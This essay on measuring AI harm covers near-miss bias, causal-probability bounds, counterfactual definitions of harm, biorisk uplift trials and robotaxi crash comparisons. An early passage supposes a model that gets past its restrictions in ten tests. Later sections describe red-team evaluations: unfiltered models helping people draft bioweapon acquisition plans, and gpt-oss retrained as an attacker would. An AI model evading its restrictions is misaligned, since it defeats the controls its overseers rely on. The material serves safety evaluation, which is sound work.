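Few experiments have studied people who review safety for a living. One of the closest is Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), whose participants included NASA staff and contractors as well as students. Participants read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped a review and not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a lucky angle to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was at an unlucky angle and was lost.

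In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, a manager made the same decisions in three versions of a mission, which ended in a clean success, a near miss or a loss. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, even though they had read that only luck had saved the mission. They rated him much lower after the loss. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk because they felt safer, although nothing they had learned made the danger smaller.

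This could affect AI developers that rely on a record without serious accidents. Suppose a model gets past its restrictions in ten tests and by luck does no damage. A reviewer might count these tests as evidence of safety, even though the restrictions failed in all ten. The reviewer has compared the outcome with the intended one, no harm, and has not imagined what would have happened with worse luck.

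The study also has a limit common to most vignette research, which is that its participants read a short story in which the cause was already known. A real reviewer has to find the cause, and may have weeks, technical records and colleagues who disagree. Some conditions of a real review should reduce bias, but others, such as pressure from the company under review, could increase it. Experience may also reduce it a little. In the study of judges, the gap in damages was smaller among those with more years on the bench, though this effect was only marginally significant.

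These experiments also cannot establish which alternatives people ought to consider. Even if nine in ten reviewers overlook a safeguard that nobody in the industry uses, it may be one the developer should have used. The research is useful in practice for predicting which alternatives reviewers are likely to miss, so that someone can point them out.

Small changes in wording can affect which alternatives people imagine. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people who had come through earlier storms unharmed were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one, because they saw their escape as a disaster that hadn't happened. If the story included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car, they saw the escape as a disaster that had nearly happened and became more cautious.

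## Trials and formulas that measure what an AI system added

Imagining how an event might have gone differently is guesswork, and a randomised trial replaces part of that guesswork with measurement. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, give one an AI system and the other something else, called the baseline, and compare the results. They call this an uplift trial when they want to measure how much the system improves people's performance at a task. AI developers often run such trials on tasks related to weapons, to learn whether a model would help an attacker.

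### From success rates to causes

Suppose 5% of people complete a harmful task with a developer's model, 2% with a web search and 4.5% with a rival's model. The risk difference is one rate minus another, so the model adds 3 percentage points compared with a web search. The risk ratio (RR) is one rate divided by another, so the RR for the same comparison is 2.5.

Neither figure shows whether the model made the difference for a particular person who succeeded. That is the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that a harm which did occur would not have occurred without a given cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it formally in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, worked out how much a trial can reveal about it. If chance alone decides who gets the model, the probability of necessity lies between two bounds:

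1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − *b*)/*a*

Here *a* is the success rate with the model and *b* is the rate with the baseline. If the risk ratio is below 1, the lower bound is zero.

An example with 1,000 people shows where the bounds come from. With the model, 50 of them would succeed, and with a web search, 20 would. If all 20 are among the 50, the other 30 succeed only because they had the model, which gives the lower bound of 30/50, or 0.6. If the 20 are entirely different people, who search well but whom the model would mislead, then all 50 succeed only because they had the model, which gives the upper bound of 1. The trial can't show which is true, because each person can make a first attempt with only one of the two tools.

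With the rival's model as the baseline, 45 people would have succeeded anyway, so as few as 5 of the 50 may owe their success to the developer's model:

| Baseline | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3 points | 2.5 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Rival's model | 0.5 points | 1.11 | 0.1 to 1 |

A critic can therefore quote 0.6 and the developer 0.1, and both will have calculated correctly. But both figures are minimums, so the developer would be wrong to present 0.1 as the chance that its model mattered.

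The minimum becomes the exact value if we also assume that the model never stops anyone who would have succeeded with the baseline. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. It is reasonable for a poison, which rarely saves someone who would otherwise have died, but less so for an AI model, which can give wrong instructions. It is least plausible when the baseline is another model, since two models make different mistakes. If success with one model were independent of success with the other, the second row's figure would be 0.955. Skilled people will tend to succeed with both, so the true figure is probably lower, but there is no reason to expect it to be as low as 0.1.

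The same formula shows why a good average is weak evidence about one accident. The medical chatbot described earlier made 12 serious errors per 10,000 consultations, compared with 20 for a web search. The risk ratio is 0.6, so the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1. A web search might also have led to serious errors in anywhere from none to all 12 of those consultations.

### Risk ratios and the civil standard of proof

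A probability of necessity above 0.5 would satisfy the civil standard of proof. If the people who had the product were otherwise comparable with those who didn't, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees this, because 1 − 1/2 is 0.5. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a criterion of legal responsibility.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that a product may have caused most of the injuries among its users even when the ratio is below 2. The paper gives figures for an exposure that raises the rate of harm from 10% to 40% in one group of people and lowers it from 80% to 10% in another. If the groups are the same size, the exposure cuts the overall rate from 45% to 25%, and an AI system with a record like this would deserve a licence. But of every 50 people harmed after exposure, 40 belong to the first group,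 and at least 30 of those would otherwise have escaped harm. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 0.6 across both groups, and at least 0.75 for a victim known to belong to the first, so the system would also lose many lawsuits.

A trial can also mislead a court because it assigns a product to people who would normally choose whether to use it. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In the manufacturer's trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, which gives a risk ratio of 1.14 and a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. In ordinary use, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Based on the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those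 deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but uplift trials can have the same problem, because attackers choose their tools and a trial gives a model to people who might never have picked it.

A cut-off at 2 is also abrupt. Suppose 100 people sue, each with a probability of necessity of 0.48. About 48 of them would have been unhurt without the product, but all 100 lose. If the probability were 0.52, all 100 would win, including about 48 whom the product didn't injure.

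A court would need a different baseline from those in the table. The but-for test compares the defendant's conduct with lawful conduct, so the relevant trial would compare the model with the same model plus whatever safeguard the law required.

### Definitions of harm that need a default

The formulas so far do not specify the baseline, so someone else has to choose it. Researchers trying to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it have had the same problem.

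In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the common philosophical view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action, which the analyst must specify. In each possible case, the harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would have been no better off. The benefit is the amount by which she is better off under the action than under the default, or zero if she is no better off. Averaging over the possible cases gives the expected harm and expected benefit. The action's average effect compared with the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

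Two treatments can have the same death rate but cause different amounts of harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20 patients in 100 die. All 20 who die after treatment 1 would have died without it, but half of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is therefore zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 deaths per patient for treatment 2. Counting deaths in a trial would not distinguish the treatments, so the doctor also needs to know how each one works.

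Suppose a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The harm attributed to the doctor depends on the default. It is zero if the default is no treatment, because the doctor took the default action, and 0.6 of a life if the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of such patients. Richens and colleagues use treatment 1 as the default when clinical guidelines require the doctor to give it, and no treatment when the person who does nothing is a passer-by with no duty of care. They offer no general method for choosing a default.

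Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that anyone who performs the default action does no harm by definition. For example, a doctor may prescribe the standard drug, and the patient may have a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the drug did no harm, which is absurd. Likewise, if the default is whatever other developers do, a developer who copies them can never harm anyone. Richens and his co-authors answer that the analyst should compare such a drug with no treatment, because the question is about the drug and not the doctor's duty. This seems right, but it also means that their definition doesn't stop an analyst from picking a convenient default.

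Beckers and colleagues instead use a default outcome, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms her if it causes an outcome below that level rather than a better one. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in much of Europe. The harm is "strict" if the alternative to the event would also not have left her even worse off.

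One of their examples resembles a real dispute about automated driving. A car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a motorway. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury instead of the serious one he would have suffered if it had done nothing. No injury scores 1, a minor injury 0.5 and a serious injury 0. If Bob could expect to arrive unhurt, the default is 1, and the car harmed him because he scored only 0.5. If the default for such an emergency is the serious crash, it is 0, and the car did him no harm because he scored above it.

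The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. The manufacturer had limited the car to hitting the fence or doing nothing, and hitting the fence was better. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm, deny that it was strict and argue that the car was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, adding that third option to the list makes the harm strict. Beckers and his co-authors don't say who should win. They also describe a hospital whose AI system misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught. The hospital answers that the system is more accurate overall, so the family should compare the death only with what could have happened under the policy of using it. Overall accuracy may well justify that policy, but it is no reason to tell the family that the missed tumour did the patient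 no harm.

Both definitions can also handle the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Alice clearly harmed Bob, and they get this answer by ignoring her theft's effect on Eve. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. There they count the effect on Eve, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. If that distinction is sound, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's chatbot would have given it, unless the developer's own chatbot gave the answer to keep the user from something worse.

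### What uplift trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for parts of a hazardous procedure. The control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually catch dangerous requests.

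The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If the true ratio were 2.62, at least 62% of the successes in the AI group would have depended on the models.

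The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Their other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Because completion rates were so low, the team added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details, and slightly fewer people finished with AI than without. That difference could be chance, but a real difference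 of this kind would violate monotonicity.

The participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial measured what access to AI in general added to internet access. It is not evidence of what any one company's models added to the other two companies' models.

Trials of written plans have produced larger effects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company uses the internet as its baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to the document Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, the control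 group averaged 25% (± 13), people with Claude Sonnet 4 42% (± 11) and people with Claude Opus 4 63% (± 13). Every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that a score of up to 2.8 times the control group's would keep risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, which the company thought was close enough to 2.8 that it applied stronger protections. This was sensible because the ratio was uncertain. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8, and with so few people a difference that small could easily be luck. The choice of baseline matters even more, since Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of only 1.5 compared with Sonnet 4, the smaller model that Anthropic released alongside it. The 2.53 figure also can't be used in the formula for the probability of necessity, because it is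 a ratio of marks for a plan and not of successful attacks.

A later trial of Claude Mythos Preview used both kinds of baseline. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the best-scoring group using the new model. People using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

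Amazon ran a much bigger trial of written plans, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people with some scientific education but no expertise, and assigned them to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group planned with only a search engine and another with an unreleased model. A third used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

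The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who added it later. Only the improvement in the radiological scenario met these criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Requiring both kinds of improvement makes the test stricter than it sounds, because a model that greatly helped beginners but did little for people with an existing plan would not pass. For the second comparison, Gupta and colleagues measured each revised plan against the same person's plan from the day before, but no group spent a second day revising with a search engine. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra day, so this comparison probably overstates what the model added.

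The largest effects come from tasks that people do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so people with more practice might gain more.

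*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Hong and her colleagues offer a similar explanation. Both of their groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A result for one kind of task doesn't refute a result for the other. A developer who cites only the laboratory trial is selecting a task, which can bias a comparison as much as selecting a baseline.

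### Comparing a model with other models

In all of these trials except the one for Mythos Preview, the main control group had no AI, which makes the baseline close to a pre-AI one. Comparing against that baseline overstates what a single release adds, so developers of open-weight models have compared their models with competitors' models.

OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. It was possibly a little more capable in biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI gave these results as part of its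 reason for releasing gpt-oss.

Retraining the model first was a strength, because it tested what a determined attacker could turn it into. The comparison with other open models, which gave the answer "perhaps slightly worse", was more informative than the comparison with o3. OpenAI could monitor and block people who used o3, but not people who had downloaded gpt-oss, so the other open models were the more realistic alternative for someone planning an attack. The study was not an uplift trial, because it measured the models' abilities without giving them to people.

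By November 2026, gpt-oss had become part of the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others, including the larger version of gpt-oss, and concludes that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. On a 100-question test of practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the thirteen, and the runner-up scored 60.7%. A typical human expert scored no more than 31% on questions in their own specialty. The company bases its conclusion on Beam's 0.3-point lead over the next model rather than its lead of about 30 points over experts. This is a fair way to estimate what one more release changes. But all thirteen models beat the experts, and the next developer can include Beam in its own comparison.

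An uplift trial could also measure what a new model adds if the control group used a rival's model, but the trial would have to be very large. In the example with success rates of 5% and 2%, researchers would need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference between 5% and 4.5%, they would need about 28,000 in each group. A developer who runs a small trial against a good rival model can therefore expect to find "no significant difference" even if there is one.

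### What a null result leaves open

Null results also go out of date. The review of biosecurity research describes an early OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot found no uplift either, but it had only eight participants, and even those without AI did surprisingly well. By 2025 Anthropic was treating its own trial of written plans as an update to the older findings, because the models had improved so much. Hong and colleagues say their own results can go out of date too, and warn against using them to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

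Even a large, recent trial would measure only part of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks misuse down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Uplift trials mostly estimate the chance of success. If a model left that chance unchanged but encouraged twice as many people to try, the expected damage would double and the trial would show no uplift. In the laboratory trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks, which hints that AI may encourage more attempts.

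A developer who wants to show that its model adds little can set in advance the largest increase it would accept, as the safety-case pattern by Lee and colleagues requires, and then check that the whole confidence interval falls below that limit. The laboratory trial would fail this test even with a generous limit of twice the control group's success rate, because its interval extends to 2.62 times that rate.

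## Robotaxi crash records and model human drivers

A trial comparing an AI system with a close substitute may need tens of thousands of participants. Driverless taxis produce evidence on that scale in normal operation. They use the same streets as human drivers, American regulators require their operators to report crashes, and police records show how often people crash nearby. No other field has as much data comparing an AI system's accidents with people's.

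### Waymo's record

Most of this evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are the usual 95% ranges for counts of this size, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

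| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They vary by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage still too low.

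### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo takes human crashes from police records and human mileage from official estimates for the counties it serves. It excludes freeways from both the human and Waymo data because its cars have driven few miles on them. Several other choices also affect the result.

The human benchmark depends heavily on location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. The gap between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix is therefore mainly due to the different human benchmarks.

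Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes, since federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those go unreported, the figures for them understate its advantage over human drivers.

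Waymo also leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was legally parked. The police data on human drivers leave out the same kinds of incidents, so the two counts match in what they cover. But if a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a lamp post, Waymo's count doesn't include the crash.

The human figures include old cars, which lack newer safety features. To check whether this matters, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the vehicles explains very little of the difference.

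Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can bias the comparison against the robotaxi. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles. If a critic compares that rate with the human crash rate, a fleet that drives exactly as well as people will seem about 1.7 times as dangerous. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles, and comparing a fleet's own count with it would cause this error.

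In 2025 researchers from Waymo, insurers and universities published RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a checklist for studies of this kind. It tells researchers to reconcile the different reporting rules for people and machines, to match places and conditions as closely as the data allow, and to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In the checklist's example of the last point, a system that goes a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000 has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while one that goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000 has 50% fewer, even though each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles.

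### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the researchers read the operators' descriptions of robotaxi crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

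Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that were certainly or possibly serious enough, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). The same data give very different answers under other rules about which crashes to count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
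| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Certainly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Certainly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 crashes would be unfair to Waymo, because most were scrapes that a human driver would never have reported, but counting only 25 would be too generous. Teoh and his co-authors counted the doubtful cases against Waymo and explained why, which makes their choice a good example of a non-selective baseline.

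Police were involved in 16% of the robotaxi crashes classed as too minor to report, so some of these may have been misclassified. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars and all the police-involved crashes should have counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

The two studies differ most over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in crashes of all kinds and 76% in injury crashes. Their human benchmark, which covers a wider region that includes Oakland, is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of this gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on the busiest districts. Waymo's benchmark is better suited to estimating how its cars affect safety on the streets they use. The choice of benchmark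 greatly affects the size of the estimated benefit, but Waymo's own injury crash rate of 0.67 per million miles is still 47% below the lower human figure.

The IIHS study is not wholly independent. Its mileage figures come from Waymo, operators wrote the crash descriptions, and two of its three authors helped to write the RAVE checklist alongside Waymo employees. The descriptions are a weakness because they seem to understate the automated vehicles' part in crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such descriptions from all operators and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle did the striking.

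Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to study which vehicle hit the other in the more serious rear-end crashes. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. This supports the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, and it doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage or the operators' written accounts. But Jang compared only the mix of crashes, so the study can't show how often robotaxis crash.

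### Empty cars and extra miles

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often somebody is hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in Waymo's rates.

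The benchmark treats each robotaxi mile as a replacement for a mile that a person would have driven, but some robotaxi miles are extra traffic. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and an empty car on its way to a pickup may replace nobody's driving. On Waymo's figures, robotaxis would reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving (0.67 ÷ 3.77), because a mile that replaces human driving avoids far more risk than an extra mile adds. The actual share is probably well above 18%, but the crash records don't include it.

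### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla publishes a much simpler comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, and one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. That is 89% fewer crashes per mile, a larger reduction than IIHS found for Waymo.

The two results measure different things. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, so Tesla's figure describes the person and the software together. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and have mostly done so on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The American average covers every kind of road and cars of every age. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national data include many less severe ones.

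In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), broken down by type of road. This partly answers the objection about motorways. A fair test would compare the same car models on the same roads with the system on and off, and count the same kinds of crash in both cases.

Tesla's critics can also choose a misleading figure. Most federal crash reports about driver-assistance systems involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Other robotaxi companies are even harder to assess. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

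### What an average leaves open

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have reduced crashes, on average, on the streets where they have replaced human driving. It is much weaker evidence about snow, freeways, future software or another company's cars. It also can't show whether a particular crash was avoidable. Some of the people hurt in the 183 injury crashes might have been safe with a human driver and, as with the medical chatbot's errors, a better average doesn't show how many.

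It also leaves open which human driver the cars should match. The people in Waymo's benchmark include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that this compares robotaxis with how people actually drive and not with how well a person could drive, and they regard both as legitimate questions. At least three baselines are in use:

- **The average driver** is the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change a city's crashes.
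- **The attentive driver** is sober, awake and watching the road. Waymo calls its version NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict".
- **The careful and competent driver** also adjusts to the surroundings, for example by slowing down near a school before any child has stepped out.

Official statistics don't record how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a local crash rate for such drivers. To do better than Waymo, they would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. To compare its cars with attentive drivers directly, Waymo uses a reference driver, a computer model that estimates what a person would have done in a given traffic conflict.

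### How NIEON times a reaction

Laboratory studies often measure how long people take to respond to a signal such as a brake light. Real traffic conflicts may have no clear signal, and people react faster when danger develops quickly. A fixed reaction time therefore makes the simulated driver too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes NIEON, a model human driver whose response time is measured from the moment events depart from what the driver expected, which its designers call the onset of surprise. If the car ahead brakes hard, the surprise is immediate and the simulated driver responds quickly. If an oncoming car drifts gradually across the line, evidence of danger builds up slowly and the response takes longer. A second model then calculates how the driver brakes or swerves.

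Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's system against NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, another road user created the danger and the system or NIEON had to respond. Across 16 conflicts the results were:

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
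| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system left less than half as much serious-injury risk as NIEON did (7% compared with 16%), and it did no worse than NIEON in any of the 16 cases. Beating NIEON is harder than beating the average driver, because no real person is always alert. But a difference of two collisions is small, and the percentages describe software from several years ago, since Waymo announced them in 2022.

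The choice of cases may also favour the machine. All 16 conflicts come from fatal crashes, so they are situations that human drivers failed to resolve. They leave out situations that people handle routinely but that might confuse a machine. Crash rates on real roads don't have this gap, because they include every kind of mistake that the cars make.

### The speed before the conflict

A more basic objection concerns when the simulation begins. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 40 feet ahead of a car going 25 miles an hour. An attentive driver who takes one second to react, then brakes hard, hits the child at about 24 miles an hour. A machine that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard hits the child at about 13 miles an hour. In a simulation that begins when the child appears, the machine does much better.

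Suppose a careful driver had seen children on the pavement and slowed to 15 mph. With the same one-second reaction and the same braking, this driver stops about 7 feet short of the child. A comparison that gives the robotaxi and the model driver the same approach speed leaves out the decision to slow down, which would have prevented the collision. People raised the same objection after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

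Scanlon and his co-authors acknowledge the distinction between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and claim to have tested only the second. Leaving out the first can also hide good driving by the machine. In Waymo's earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. The comparison with NIEON excludes those cases.

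### What the Reference Driver adds

Waymo's newer model is called ReD, for Reference Driver. Its designers, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, work at Waymo and Delft University of Technology and published it in *Nature Communications*. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change and which manoeuvre the driver chooses, in a cycle that repeats every fifth of a second:

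1. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast that image grows. Very slow growth is imperceptible, so the driver notices distant braking late.
2. The driver imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take. At first these mostly obey the rules of the road, but once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver takes illegal paths seriously too.
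3. The driver compares the likely result of the current plan with the best result possible. The shortfall is the surprise, and it adds up over time.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver considers a range of new plans that involve braking, steering or both. The choice weighs the risk of a collision against costs such as harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane.

The third step has a simple formula:

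*E*(now) = *E*(one step earlier) + *λ* × surprise

Here *E* is the accumulated evidence that the plan is failing, and *λ* sets how quickly it builds up. The driver makes a new plan when *E* reaches 1. In one simulation, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 for surprise to raise *E* to 1, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds. If the new plan also starts to fail, *E* builds up again and the driver makes another plan.

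The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it without further changes on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. The model also reproduced human failures. When an oncoming car veered into the lane at an intermediate angle that left no obvious way out, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. That fell to 52% when the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans. Each simulator comparison included only 21 to 26 people, so these results are encouraging but not conclusive.

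Schumann and colleagues fitted ReD to the reactions of ordinary drivers, not drivers selected for being especially careful. The published tests therefore support a more modest description than Waymo's, which calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful, competent" human driver. A system that does better than ReD has responded better than a realistic attentive driver would in an emergency. This is valuable evidence, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would have got into the same emergency.

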